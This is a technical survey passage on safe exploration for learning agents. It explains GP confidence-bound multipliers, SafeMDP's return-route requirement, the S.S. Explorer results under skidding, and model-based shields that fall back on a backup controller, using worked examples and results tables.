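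b = B + (R/σₙ)√(2 ln(1/δ) + ln det(I + K/σₙ²)).

Everything in the formula except B and R comes from the chosen settings and the measured states. Because the multiplier depends on those states, nobody can calculate it before the run, so the formula does not predict how many measurements exploration will take.

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues found that Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori's 2012 doctoral thesis already implied a bound at least as good as those of 2017 and 2021. Few machine learning researchers had used it.

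In the ratio R/σₙ, which is easy to get wrong, R describes the real noise and σₙ² is the noise variance that the GP formulas assume. If the real noise is Gaussian with the assumed variance, R equals σₙ and the ratio is 1. The 2017 bound omits this ratio because it requires an assumed noise variance of at least 1, so it does not apply as it stands to the running example, where the noise variance is 0.01.

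As printed, the main theorem of Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe also lacks the ratio. Their proof contains it, and Fiedler, Menn and colleagues restate the theorem with it. For the first reading of the running example, with B = 1 and δ = 0.05, the printed formula gives b = 1.26 and the corrected one gives 4.26. The smaller value can't be right, because the true value at position 0 would then fall outside the interval whenever the noise exceeds about 1.26 standard deviations. That happens about 21% of the time, instead of the guaranteed 5% or less.

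With the corrected bound, the case that gave 1,150 looks very different. Take B = 1 and δ = 0.05 again, let the information gain be 10, and let R and σₙ both be 0.1. Then

b = 1 + √(2 × 3.0 + 2 × 10) ≈ 6.1.

The next table applies several multipliers to the first reading of 1 in the running example, so that their effects can be compared.

| Source of the multiplier | b | Distance certified |
|---|---|---|
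| Fixed value in the rover simulation | 1.41 | 0.63 |
| Common fixed value | 2 | 0.46 |
| Computed from the first reading alone | 4.26 | 0.21 |
| Function drawn from the prior, 100 states, step 100 | 5.9 | 0.14 |
| Fixed function, information gain of 10 | 6.1 | 0.13 |
| Srinivas and colleagues, fixed function | 1,150 | none |

A multiplier of 6.1 makes the agent cautious but still able to move. It is close to the 5.9 that the Bayesian argument requires for 100 states, although the two guarantees depend on different assumptions.

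Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe tested their bound on 50 artificial functions. For each function they generated 10,000 data sets of 50 noisy readings, and checked whether the function stayed inside the interval at every point of a fine grid. With the squared exponential kernel, the average multiplier was 4.20 for δ = 0.1 and 4.88 for δ = 0.0001, so making the failure probability a thousand times smaller widened the interval by only 16%. No function left its interval in any repetition.

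This result needs two qualifications. The reported multipliers fit the printed formula without the noise ratio. If the regression assumed the true noise variance of 0.25, the corrected formula gives at least 6.4 instead of 4.20. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe also note that a perfect record on random functions may reflect how they generated the functions. The bound has to hold for every function with the permitted norm, and a random generator may never produce the worst one.

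They also offer a formula that avoids the determinant, but it applies only when the measured states do not depend on the noise. An engineer who fixes the test points in advance can use it, but an exploring agent cannot because it chooses each state after seeing earlier readings.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly widens the conditions under which such bounds hold. An exact GP is slow on large data sets because the work grows with the cube of the number of readings, and Jagdt and colleagues found no uniform bound for the usual faster approximations. They approximate the kernel with a limited number of sine and cosine waves and prove a uniform bound with two extra terms for the approximation error. In their simulations, these terms shrink as the number of waves increases, and the interval approaches that of the exact GP.

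Other studies relax the assumption about noise. *Vector-valued self-normalized concentration inequalities beyond sub-Gaussianity* (2025) derives inequalities for noise with heavier tails than the sub-Gaussian condition allows and shows how to use them to set the multiplier in GP-UCB. *Generalized Kernelized Bandits* (2025) proves a bound that uses the variance of the noise and, like Chowdhury and Gopalan's, does not grow with the number of features. The variance can change during the run, as long as the agent can calculate a limit on it one step ahead.

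The global method in *Practical Global and Local Bounds in Gaussian Process Regression via Chaining* (Liu and Kok, 2025) estimates limits on the expected highest and lowest values of the function over unseen data, without scaling the posterior standard deviation. The expected lowest value is an average, so it does not measure how likely a dangerously low value is.

Work on safe reinforcement learning still uses the 2017 bound. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) apply it to an agent that predicts each coordinate of its next state with a separate GP. They replace ln(1/δ) with ln(d/δ), where d is the number of coordinates, so that the confidence intervals for all coordinates hold at once. With B = 1, γ = 10 and δ = 0.05, adding a second coordinate raises the multiplier only from 6.3 to 6.4.

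All the fixed-function bounds need a value for B, and the data alone do not supply one. Vignola and colleagues assume that the designer knows it. Jagdt and colleagues estimate it for a simulated pendulum from noise-free samples, which a real machine would not provide, and use B = 20. This makes the multiplier greater than 20, which works only because their noise is tiny and the agent starts with a large set of safe measurements. Srinivas and colleagues suggest starting with a guess and doubling it when necessary. An optimiser can do this because it only loses some reward while the guess is too low, but a rover could be wrecked before the guess is first doubled.

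### What a small fixed multiplier still promises

Most practical systems use none of these formulas. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues state that, as far as they know, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had used a rule of thumb for the multiplier, which removes the theoretical guarantee. Srinivas and colleagues used the Bayesian formula on functions drawn from the correct prior, and still found that GP-UCB performed better when they divided b² by 5. In their setting, a multiplier that is too small loses some reward but does no damage.

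Turchetta and colleagues proved their safety theorem with the multiplier that comes to 1,150 in the example above, but ran the rover simulation with b² = 2, or b = 1.41. They explain that they chose the smaller value to target safety in each iteration rather than jointly over all of them, and to show that less conservative settings can be safe in practice. The rover attempted no unsafe move in 525 iterations. This is weak evidence for b = 1.41 in general, because it comes from one map and they had to tune the kernel settings to get both safety and good exploration.

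On the Bayesian reading, b = 1.41 still means that each state the agent enters has at most a 7.9% chance of being unsafe at the time of the decision, provided the safety function behaves like a draw from the prior. This holds however the agent chose the state, because the posterior already accounts for all the data. Over 100 such decisions, the expected number of unsafe entries is at most 8. The actual number may be far lower, since most certified states pass the test by a wide margin. But a bound of 8 is a weak guarantee for an agent that must not fail even once.

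If the readings contained no noise, the two-part formula for a fixed function would allow a multiplier of 1.41 for any function with a norm of up to 1.41. With the noise of the running example and B = 1, that multiplier leaves only 0.41 for the noise term, which needs 3.26 after a single reading at δ = 0.05. In this example, the formula gives a multiplier above 2 for every failure probability below 100%. Intervals with a multiplier of 1.41 may still contain the true function, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

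Fiedler, Menn and colleagues therefore built Real-β-SafeOpt, a version of SafeOpt that keeps the guarantee by computing its multiplier from the data at every step. It still relies on the designer's value of B, and they regard this reliance as a central obstacle to using such algorithms in practice.

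## How can an agent explore if it may enter only certified states?

With a valid confidence interval, an agent can decide which states are safe to enter. It must also choose where to measure next and find a safe route there and a safe route onwards. SafeMDP, the algorithm Turchetta and colleagues developed for the Mars rover, handles these tasks together.

### A safe state can be a trap

A conference reviewer of the paper by Turchetta and colleagues asked why an agent that is always in a safe state needs a way back. A small grid shows why. The numbers are heights in metres, each square is one metre wide, and the rover can move up, down, left or right. As before, it may climb at most 0.47 metres in one step, and downhill steps always count as safe. For simplicity, suppose the rover knows all the heights exactly.

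| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.1 | −0.6 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.1 | −0.3 |

Square B2 is a pit. The rover can drive in and stay there without damage, but every way out climbs at least 0.6 metres, so it could never leave. SafeMDP therefore forbids B2.

Square D2 is almost as deep, and the rover can't drive straight back from it to C2. But it can drive to D3 and then to C3, climbing 0.2 metres each time, so D2 is allowed. The rover could easily leave square D1, because both exits lead downhill, but it would have to climb at least a metre to get there.

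SafeMDP accepts a new state only if the state is safe, the agent can reach it, and the agent can return from it. Here, "cleared" describes a state that meets all three conditions, not just the safety test.

To find the states with a way back, SafeMDP works backwards from the states it cleared in the previous round. If S is the certified set and Ŝ is the cleared set from the previous round, one backward step gives

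R(S, Ŝ) = Ŝ ∪ {s in S : some action in s leads to a state in Ŝ}.

The algorithm repeats this step, replacing Ŝ with the enlarged set each time, until the set stops growing. Suppose the rover has already cleared columns A to C, except for the pit at B2. The first step adds D1 and D3, which each have a safe move into column C. The second adds D2, which has a safe move to D3. No step adds B2. The rover then removes D1 because it can't climb there, which leaves D2 and D3 as the newly cleared squares.

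A real rover doesn't know the heights, so it uses pessimistic estimates of them. A route back counts only if the rover has certified every state on it. The rover may therefore stay out of a square that has a safe exit, because it knows too little about the exit to certify it.

This caution means that the agent can always travel safely between any two cleared states. Each cleared state has a certified route back to the states cleared one round earlier, and repeating this step leads back to the safe seed. A certified route also leads from the seed to each cleared state. Since the agent can move freely within the seed, it can get from any cleared state to any other through the seed.

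Moldovan and Abbeel required a way back before SafeMDP did. Their 2012 method searches for policies that let the agent recover wherever it ends up. According to Turchetta and colleagues, that method has to solve a large linear program (an optimisation problem with linear constraints) at every time step, which is demanding even when there are few states. SafeMDP splits the problem in two, using the GP to judge which states are safe and then a simple search through the map to find the routes.

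### Choosing where to measure

The agent could simply measure the most uncertain cleared state, but that state may be surrounded by others that it has already certified. SafeMDP looks for expanders, which are cleared states where a good measurement could bring new states into the certified set. A cleared state s is an expander if at least one uncertified state s′ satisfies

u(s) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h.

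Here u(s) is the upper confidence bound at s, L is the Lipschitz constant and d is the distance between the two states. The condition holds if a safety value of u(s), the highest the agent still considers plausible at s, would certify a new state. If it would not, the agent has no reason to visit s.

One round of SafeMDP then has five steps:

1. Certify the states that pass the pessimistic safety test.
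2. Clear those that the agent can reach in one step from the previously cleared states, and from which it has a certified route back.
3. Find the expanders among the cleared states.
4. Choose the expander with the widest confidence interval and drive there by the shortest safe path.
5. Measure the safety value, update the GP and start again.

The algorithm stops when no expanders remain or when all their confidence intervals are at most ε wide, where ε is a chosen accuracy. In the version with a proof, the agent certifies states with the Lipschitz rule. The example below instead certifies them directly from the confidence interval, as the Mars simulation did, and uses L only to find expanders.

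Suppose the line in the running example has a state every 0.45 units, and the agent can move one state to the left or right. Let b = 2 and L = 2. After the first reading of 1 at position 0, the agent certifies −0.45 and 0.45. Position 0 is not an expander, because its upper bound is 1.19 and the nearest uncertified state is 0.9 away, so 1.19 − 2 × 0.9 = −0.61, which is negative. Position 0.45 has an upper bound of 1.77 and an uncertified neighbour 0.45 away. Since 1.77 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.87 is positive, it is an expander, and so is −0.45.

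The two are equally uncertain. Suppose the agent picks position 0.45 and measures a value of 0.9 there. The lower bound at position 0.9 rises from −0.84 to 0.06, so the agent can now enter that state. It next chooses between positions 0.9 and −0.45, whose intervals are both 1.21 wide. They lie at opposite ends of the cleared range, so the agent has to cross the whole range to measure both.

Such detours are a weakness of the method. Turchetta and colleagues chose the widest interval because a single measurement there provides the most information, and they acknowledge that this can lead to long paths between measurements. The rule suits an agent that needs much more time or energy to measure than to drive. For a rover with a limited battery, a nearer expander could be the better choice even if it is less uncertain.

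### What the theorem promises

Turchetta and colleagues proved that SafeMDP is safe and that it eventually finishes. Let S₀ be the safe seed. Let R̄_ε(S₀) be the set of states that an agent could clear, starting from the seed, if it learned the safety value of every cleared state to within ε. R̄₀(S₀) is the same set for an agent that learns the values exactly. The theorem has two parts, and each holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

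- Every state s that the agent enters satisfies f(s) ≥ h.
- After at most t* measurements, the cleared set Ŝ satisfies R̄_ε(S₀) ⊆ Ŝ ⊆ R̄₀(S₀).

The second part means that the agent clears everything it could clear with accuracy ε, and nothing that an agent with exact knowledge would refuse. The number t* is the smallest t for which

t / (βₜγₜ) ≥ C · |R̄₀(S₀)| / ε², where C = 8 / ln(1 + 1/σₙ²).

In this formula, βₜ is the squared width multiplier, γₜ is the maximum information gain from the previous section, and |R̄₀(S₀)| is the number of states in the region. The agent needs more measurements if the region is larger, the designer wants more accuracy, or the kernel allows the safety value to change quickly.

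The safety proof combines the uniform confidence bound with the Lipschitz rule. Suppose every interval contains the true safety value, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ. When the agent admits a state because of a certified neighbour, the neighbour's true value is at least its lower bound, and the Lipschitz rule ensures that the value at the new state is not below h. Since the seed is safe, it follows by induction that every state the agent admits is safe.

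A counting argument proves that exploration ends. While the cleared set stays the same, repeated measurements narrow the expanders' intervals. After a limited number of measurements, either the set has grown by at least one state, or every remaining interval is at most ε wide and the agent has cleared every state it can at that accuracy. The region has finitely many states, so the set cannot keep growing.

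The bound on the number of measurements is finite but can be enormous. For a region of 100 states with ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05, B = 1 and the running example's noise variance of 0.01, the formula would give t* ≈ 20 trillion measurements even if the information gain never rose above 10. Most of this comes from the very loose multiplier in the original proof. The theorem therefore shows that the agent finishes exploring, but it gives no useful estimate of how long that takes.

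Both parts depend on the following assumptions:

- The number of states is finite, and the agent knows exactly where every action leads.
- The agent starts with a safe seed in which it can move around freely.
- The safety value changes by at most L per unit of distance, and the designer knows L.
- The squared RKHS norm of the safety function is at most a known number B.
- The measurement noise averages zero whatever has happened before, and it never exceeds a known size.
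- The agent uses the width multiplier that the theorem prescribes.

The choice of L also affects what "everything it could clear" means. Suppose the true safety value is 0.5 at every state of the line, so the whole line is safe. With L = 2 and states 0.45 apart, the agent can admit a neighbour only from a state with a known value of at least 0.9, so it never leaves the seed. The theorem still holds, because R̄₀(S₀) is then just the seed. Choosing a large L to be careful therefore also shrinks the region that the agent is guaranteed to explore.

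A reviewer of the paper by Turchetta and colleagues also commented that many real safety functions have no finite Lipschitz constant L. For example, a robot arm goes from safe to unsafe at once when it hits an obstacle or a joint reaches its limit. In such cases the designer has to find another quantity that changes gradually as danger approaches, such as the distance to the obstacle.

### Driving around a crater

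The Mars simulation tested how much each part of SafeMDP contributes. The map covered 120 by 70 metres of real Martian terrain, and the rover started near the middle of the top edge. The top right corner had a hill too steep to climb, and the bottom right corner had a crater that the rover could enter but not leave, like square B2 in the small grid.

The rover used the kernel, the 25-degree safety threshold and the width multiplier of 1.41 described earlier, and its model assumed measurement noise with a standard deviation of 7.5 centimetres. Under this kernel, the height difference over a one-metre step has a standard deviation of about 89 centimetres before any measurement. The model therefore gives each unseen step about a 30% chance of being too steep, so the rover needs measurements to certify almost every move as safe.

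Turchetta and colleagues ran SafeMDP and four simpler strategies for 525 iterations each, or until the first unsafe action.

| Strategy | What it left out | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SafeMDP | nothing | explored over 80% of the safely reachable area |
| Most uncertain safe move | expanders | stayed safe but explored only a small part |
| Safety test only | the way back | soon had no safe path to its next target |
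| Route test only | the safety test | crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe move |
| Random moves | everything | attempted an unsafe move after some exploration |

The rover that used only the safety test never tried to climb a steep slope, as intended. But each step down into the crater passed that test, and the rover ended up where every way out was too steep, so it was no longer useful. An evaluation that counts only unsafe actions can easily miss this failure, because the rover took none.

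The strategy without the safety test did check that it could reach its targets and return. However, the movement model represented Mars as flat, so every square seemed reachable from every other and the check never ruled anything out.

Leaving out the expanders did not reduce safety but made exploration much slower. That strategy resembles Schreiter and colleagues' strategy, which always takes the most uncertain safe measurement. It suits a modeller who wants an accurate surrogate within the safe area. A rover meant to extend that area wastes many of those measurements, because reducing uncertainty in the interior often does not enlarge it.

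The comparison shows that each component of SafeMDP matters on this map, but it gives less evidence that SafeMDP is better than other complete methods. Two reviewers of the paper by Turchetta and colleagues pointed out that the experiment left out Moldovan and Abbeel's method, although its set-up was very similar to theirs. One of them also asked how a designer could choose the length scale and noise level before knowing the terrain, and how much the rover's safety depended on them. These questions can't be answered from a single map with tuned settings. The developers of SafeMDP later built GoOSE, a faster algorithm based on the same principle.

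### When a move can end in the wrong place

SafeMDP assumes that an action always leads where the agent expects. On sand or ice, however, a rover may skid into the square next to its target, which may be unsafe even if the target is safe. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* extends the approach to random movement. Its method, S.S. Explorer, still requires known probabilities for the possible outcomes of an action, but the outcome itself can be uncertain.

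If the rover on the small grid can skid, each move may take it to the intended square or to either square beside that one that is diagonal to its starting square. From A1, a move right to B1 or down to A2 may therefore end in the pit at B2. SafeMDP would eventually clear ten of the twelve squares on this grid, but a rover that skids can't safely leave A1.

S.S. Explorer therefore changes both route conditions. For the way back, it starts with the certified states and keeps those in which some action has a positive chance of leading to the cleared set and no chance of leaving the certified set. It then adds the states that can lead to these in the same way. A skid could still take the agent to a certified state that has no way back, so the method repeats the procedure using only the states it has kept, until none drop out.

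From any state the agent skids to within the final set, it still has an action that may bring it closer to the cleared states. No fixed number of attempts is certain to be enough, but the agent eventually returns to them with probability 1, because the set is finite and every state in it has such an action.

The condition for reaching a new state is also stricter, since the agent may try to enter it only if every possible result of the move lies in the set of states from which it can return. The agent plans its route as if the most likely result always occurred, and replans when a skid takes it elsewhere.

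A continuous space has too many possible landing points to list, so the continuous version of S.S. Explorer assumes that the landing position has a Gaussian distribution around the target. It computes an approximate mean and standard deviation for the safety value at this uncertain position and applies the usual confidence test. The standard deviation includes uncertainty about both the safety function and where the agent will land, so a state near a cliff can fail the test even if the agent knows exactly where the cliff is.

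This version must also keep the path between two states safe, because the safety value could dip below the threshold and recover before the agent arrives. With Lipschitz constant L and a longest step of d, the value can dip by at most Ld/2, halfway along the step. The method adds this amount to the safety requirement, so longer steps require a larger margin. With L = 2 and steps of 0.5, for example, the agent needs a margin of 0.5 at both ends.

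The continuous version drops the requirement that the agent have a way back. The agent checks that the positions it lands in are safe, but it can get stuck, as the rover in the crater did. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* lists restoring the return requirement as future work.

### How much does it help to plan for skids?

The first tests used a simulated robot on a square field with hazards such as craters and quicksand. Each position had a hazard level, and a level above 4 counted as a violation. The robot had to reach a goal region in eight layouts. The baseline was GoOSE, which assumes that every move succeeds, modified to check the next intended state before each step.

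In the grid version, the robot reached its intended square with a probability of only 35% and otherwise slid to one of the two diagonal squares. Over 80 trials, S.S. Explorer reached the goal every time without a violation, while the baseline succeeded in 35% of trials and entered an unsafe state in the other 65%. That difference is too large to be due to chance, but S.S. Explorer's true violation rate could still be above zero. A method with a true rate of 3.7% would have about a 5% chance of completing 80 independent trials without a violation.

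Results were worse in the continuous tests. Each method was run 425 times, with movement noise of variance 0.1 in each direction, a standard deviation of 0.32, which is more than half the robot's step length of 0.5. In two of the four methods, the robot reduced its width multiplier by 1% whenever it found no state worth visiting, down to a minimum of 1.45.

| Method | Reached the goal | Entered an unsafe state | Neither |
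|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 41.8% | 49.8% | 8.4% |
| Baseline, shrinking multiplier | 48.2% | 51.3% | 0.5% |
| S.S. Explorer | 70.4% | 6.8% | 22.8% |
| S.S. Explorer, shrinking multiplier | 88.5% | 9.9% | 1.6% |

Planning for skids reduced the violation rate from about one run in two to one in fifteen, which is still far too high for a robot that must not fail even once. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* attributes most of these failures to poorly chosen GP settings. The movement model can't have been the main cause, because S.S. Explorer used a noise variance of 0.1025, almost exactly the true value.

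The shrinking multiplier gave S.S. Explorer 77 more successes and 13 more violations, or about one extra violation for every six extra successes. Whether this is a good trade depends on how serious a failure would be. It might be acceptable for a warehouse robot that can knock over a box, but it would be hard to justify for a rover on Mars. Another drawback is that the rule lowers the safety standard when the agent has run out of states it can enter with confidence.

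A second set of tests raised the noise variance step by step to 0.3 and used three GP settings. The standard S.S. Explorer became so cautious in heavy noise that it reached the goal about as often as the baseline, although its violation rate rose more slowly. The version with a shrinking multiplier reached the goal most often. One of the GP settings used length scales fitted to dense samples taken across the whole field in advance. These length scales were so short that the robot became very uncertain a small distance from its measurements and explored too cautiously.

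### Pushing objects that might tip over

The same method can treat an unknown object as a source of uncertain movement. In another simulation, a robot arm had to cross a table that held rows of containers. The containers looked alike, but their masses ranged from 0.25 to 5 kilograms and their centres of mass differed. The arm couldn't avoid them all, so it had to find out which ones it could push without tipping any more than 18 degrees.

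Moving objects are difficult for a GP because a measurement at a fixed place on the table is no longer informative once the object has moved. S.S. Explorer therefore describes the arm's position relative to each object. If pushing a container near its base was safe once, that result remains informative after the container has slid ten centimetres. The method fits a separate GP to each object and applies the safety test to the most pessimistic prediction among them. It doesn't model contact between objects, so it can't predict that one container will knock over the next.

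The baseline used the same relative positions but ignored uncertainty about movement. In 55 trials over eleven arrangements, it reached the other side in 36% of trials and violated the tipping limit in 51%. S.S. Explorer reached the other side in 82% of trials and violated the limit in 3.6% when it assumed a movement variance of 0.000175 square metres. When it assumed a variance of 0.0002, it had no violations, but its success rate fell to 76%. The two settings differ by only two violations, which is weak evidence that the higher assumed variance is safer.

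The researchers also tested the method on a real arm, using crisp tubes weighted with rocks and packing foam. S.S. Explorer crossed the table safely in both arrangements of the tubes, whereas an arm that drove straight to its goal knocked them over. The method can therefore run on real equipment, but two arrangements are too few to estimate a failure rate. In the object tests, the designer also had to choose the movement variance by judgement, because the arm had no correct model of how an unknown container responds to a push.

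## What changes when the agent must also learn how the system moves?

The rover had a model of where each move would take it and had to learn which squares were dangerous. For many machines, the problem is reversed. An engineer who builds a cart that balances a pole can list the unsafe states in advance, such as those where the pole leans more than 12 degrees, but may not know how far a given push tilts the pole. S.S. Explorer allowed for skids, but the designer had to supply their probabilities.

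An agent that has to learn the effects of its actions needs a surrogate of the dynamics, the rule that gives the next state for each state and action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) fits a separate GP to each number that describes the state. The cart and pole need four: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and angular speed. Each GP predicts from the state and action how much its number changes in one time step. Jagdt and colleagues start from an engineer's equations and use the GPs only for the error in those equations. The norm bound B then has to cover only that error, which is small if the equations are good.

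The agent has to judge whether a whole trajectory is safe, not just the next state. Suppose a car drives at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 10 metres to stop. If it is 8 metres from a wall, it is still undamaged but can no longer avoid the crash.

### How uncertainty grows along a trajectory

The surrogate predicts one step at a time. To look two steps ahead, the agent has to predict from a state that is itself a prediction, so the second prediction contains its own error plus the first error, which the system's dynamics may have amplified or reduced.

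Suppose each one-step prediction can be wrong by at most 0.1, and the system multiplies existing error by a factor a at each step. The largest possible error is then e₁ = 0.1 after one step and eₜ₊₁ = a · eₜ + 0.1 after t + 1 steps.

| Steps ahead | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 1.32 |
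| 10 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 11.33 |

An upright pole behaves like the last column, because the further it leans, the faster it falls. A controller that moves the cart back under the pole can make the system behave more like the first column, where the error never exceeds 0.2. These methods therefore usually plan with feedback, using a rule that responds to the state the system has actually reached rather than a fixed list of actions. In practice the 0.1 also varies, rising as the trajectory moves away from the data, just as σ rose with distance from the first measurement in the running example.

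The table adds up worst-case errors. The surrogate estimates one fixed function, so if it underestimates the effect of a push in one state, it will probably do the same in the next state, which is close by, and the errors then add up as in the table. If the errors at different steps were independent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a = 1, many would cancel and the standard deviation after ten steps would be only 0.32. Some of the methods below account for the correlation between errors and some don't.

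### Why a plan must end somewhere safe

An agent can look only a limited number of steps ahead, and a plan that is safe for ten steps may end in a state like the car's, 8 metres from the wall. The usual remedy is to require every plan to end in a terminal safe set. This is a set of safe states paired with a backup controller, a simple rule for choosing actions that keeps the system inside the set indefinitely.

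With this requirement, one safe plan is enough to keep the agent safe from then on, provided that the confidence intervals contain the true dynamics. The agent carries out the first action of its plan and looks for a new plan that also ends in the terminal set. If it finds none, it continues with the old plan, and the backup controller takes over once the agent reaches the set.

The terminal set plays the same role as the rover's safe seed, and the designer must supply it too. For a car, it could be the set of states in which the car is stationary. For a pole on a cart, it is a small region around the upright position, and the designer must know the dynamics there fairly well to find it.

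### The first two constructions

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues, 2017) uses a Lyapunov function to certify a region from which the system returns to rest. Like energy, this function assigns each state a number that is zero at rest and positive elsewhere. If a policy lowers this number whenever it is between zero and some level c, a system that starts below c stays below c and eventually comes to rest.

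Because the dynamics are unknown, the agent applies this test to the highest value of the Lyapunov function that the GP's confidence interval allows. Suppose the state is a single position x and the Lyapunov function is x². At x = 0.5, the function is 0.25. If the GP's interval for the next position is 0.1 to 0.4, the function will be at most 0.16, so the state passes. At x = 1, with an interval of 0.6 to 1.1, the function could rise from 1 to 1.21, so the state fails and the certified region must end before x = 1. The agent then takes measurements inside the region, which narrows the intervals and lets the region grow. In a simulation, Berkenkamp and colleagues improved a neural network policy for an inverted pendulum without the pendulum falling over.

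The method tests the states on a fine grid and uses a Lipschitz constant to cover the states between grid points. The grid limits the method to small systems. With ten grid points per coordinate, a system with four coordinates has 10,000 points, and one with eleven has 100 billion.

Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, avoided the grid by checking only the trajectory the agent is about to follow. In model predictive control, a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first action and plans again from the new state. Koller and colleagues enclosed the possible states at each step in an ellipsoid. They computed each ellipsoid from the previous one by moving it according to a linear approximation of the known equations, then enlarging it to cover the error of that approximation, the variation of the unknown part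 of the dynamics within the ellipsoid, and the GP's confidence interval. The controller may use a plan only if every ellipsoid lies in the permitted region and the last lies in the terminal set.

This enclosure holds even if the surrogate makes the same mistake at every step. But the ellipsoids grow quickly, roughly as in the table above, so the controller can certify only short plans. It must also solve an optimisation problem at every time step. An extended version from 2019 applied the method to a cart-pole reinforcement learning task.

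### Overriding a learned policy

Goodall separates learning from safety. A neural network learns to collect reward, and a check called a shield decides at each step whether the system may carry out the action that the network proposes. The check works as follows:

1. Predict the state that follows the proposed action.
2. Predict the states after that, assuming that the backup controller takes over at once. The default is a recovery of 20 steps.
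3. Draw an ellipsoid around each predicted state.
4. Carry out the proposed action if every ellipsoid lies in the safe region and the last lies in the terminal set. Otherwise, use the backup controller's action.

Before each action, the shield only has to check whether the backup controller could still return the system to safety afterward. If not, the backup controller takes over immediately, and the check at the previous step has already shown that it can return the system to safety from the current state. The shield doesn't have to examine the network itself, which could be arbitrarily complicated.

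The ellipsoids come from moment matching. A Gaussian distribution that passes through a curved function does not stay Gaussian, so the method replaces the result with a Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance. Both have exact formulas when the kernel is squared exponential and the backup controller is linear. The alternative is to simulate many random recoveries and count the failures. To show with 99% confidence that the risk is below 1 in 10,000, the agent would need about 46,000 simulated recoveries without a single failure for every decision. In a speed test on the cart and pole with a recovery of 100 steps, moment matching took 6.5 seconds, while 5,000 simulated recoveries took 116 seconds.

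Goodall proves a lower limit on the probability that a whole run stays safe, by adding up the risks allowed at each step. A run of 200 steps with a risk of 0.0001 per step gives 98%, which is the figure reported for the cart and pole. (The paper names 0.00001 as the risk per step, but that would give 99.8%.)

The size of the ellipsoids does not quite match this claim. They use the multiplier from the single-state rule, b = Φ⁻¹(1 − α), which is 3.72 for a risk of 0.0001. That is correct for one flat boundary at one step, but in four dimensions an ellipsoid of this size contains only about 99.2% of a Gaussian distribution. The cart and pole have four boundaries, two for position and two for angle, so a 20-step recovery involves 80 separate risks, not counting the edges of the terminal set. Splitting 0.0001 among them would require a multiplier of about 4.7. This is easy to fix, but the experiments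 used 3.82.

The theorem also assumes that the predicted distributions are Gaussian. Goodall tested this with 5,000 approximate samples per step. On one task, in which a moving point has to steer round an obstacle, the samples failed the test at 13 of 21 steps, including the last nine. These failures may not be serious, because a test with so many samples detects even small deviations. Passing the test would also prove little, because a limit of 1 in 10,000 depends on the far tail of the distribution, where on average only 0.5 of the 5,000 samples would fall.

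Moment matching also treats the surrogate's error at each step as independent of the last, although such errors tend to repeat. This can make the ellipsoids too small, especially when data are scarce. The test for a Gaussian shape does not address this weakness.

### Results with the shield

The experiments covered ten tasks. Two of the baselines, CPO and PPO-Lag, are ordinary learning algorithms that only limit the expected cost and use no model of the dynamics. The other two, MPS and DMPS, are earlier shields that need the exact dynamics, so they ran in simpler versions of the tasks, without noise or disturbances. The table gives the average return over five runs for half of the tasks, with the probability of staying safe in brackets.

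| Task | Goodall's shield | MPS | DMPS | CPO | PPO-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car in a valley with a wall on one side | 91.3 (100%) | 85.1 (100%) | 81.2 (100%) | −30.4 (99.5%) | 73.2 (88.4%) |
| Cart and pole, with a reward for moving | 30.7 (100%) | 43.2 (100%) | 65.1 (100%) | 152.0 (98.0%) | 171.0 (81.1%) |
| Obstacle in the direct path | 22.9 (100%) | −1.8 (100%) | 20.2 (100%) | 15.3 (93.9%) | 34.2 (0%) |
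| Straight road with a speed limit | 23.0 (100%) | 22.7 (100%) | 22.8 (100%) | 22.9 (97.4%) | 22.9 (0%) |
| Hopping robot | 1,000 (100%) | 1,000 (100%) | 1,000 (100%) | 1,005 (97.6%) | 624 (0%) |

At the end of training, the shield did about as well as methods that had the exact dynamics, and it stayed safe where the ordinary algorithms often did not. Early in training, however, the GPs were poorly calibrated (their intervals missed the true values too often), and the shielded agent violated the safety limits. The guarantee does not cover this period because it assumes a calibrated model. For an agent that must never fail, this period matters most because the agent has the least data then.

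Part of the safety also came from knowledge that a real agent might not have. Goodall derived the backup controllers from the simulators' dynamics. For the cart and pole and the car in the valley, a software tool also computed the terminal set, accounting for noise and disturbances. The claim that the dynamics are unknown therefore applies to the region outside the terminal set.

The hopping robot's results depended heavily on that set. The robot's state has eleven numbers, and its single leg touches and leaves the ground, which makes the dynamics much harder to analyse. Its terminal set was supported by 256 simulated runs per candidate set instead of a proof. The set was also tiny, so the shield rejected the learned action at all 1,000 steps. The backup controller therefore earned the entire score of 1,000, which is the reward for remaining upright. CPO scored slightly more by moving forward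 but failed in 2.4% of cases.

### Requiring safety under every sampled model

SBSRL, an algorithm by Vignola and colleagues, replaces the ellipsoids with M functions drawn at random from the GP prior. Each function is a complete guess about the dynamics, which the agent can use to simulate a policy. The agent may use a policy only if it is safe under all M functions.

A sampled function has the same error whenever the simulation returns to the same state and action, as the real surrogate does. To achieve this exactly, the program draws the function's value at the first state and action simulated, treats that value as a noise-free measurement, and draws the next value from the updated GP. As real data arrive, SBSRL also clips each function to keep it inside all the confidence intervals computed so far.

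The safety argument holds only if at least one of the M functions is within a distance ζ of the true dynamics everywhere. The agent does not know which one, but a policy that is safe under all M functions is also safe under that one. Because that function can still differ from the true dynamics by up to ζ, SBSRL tightens the safety limit by a margin that depends on ζ.

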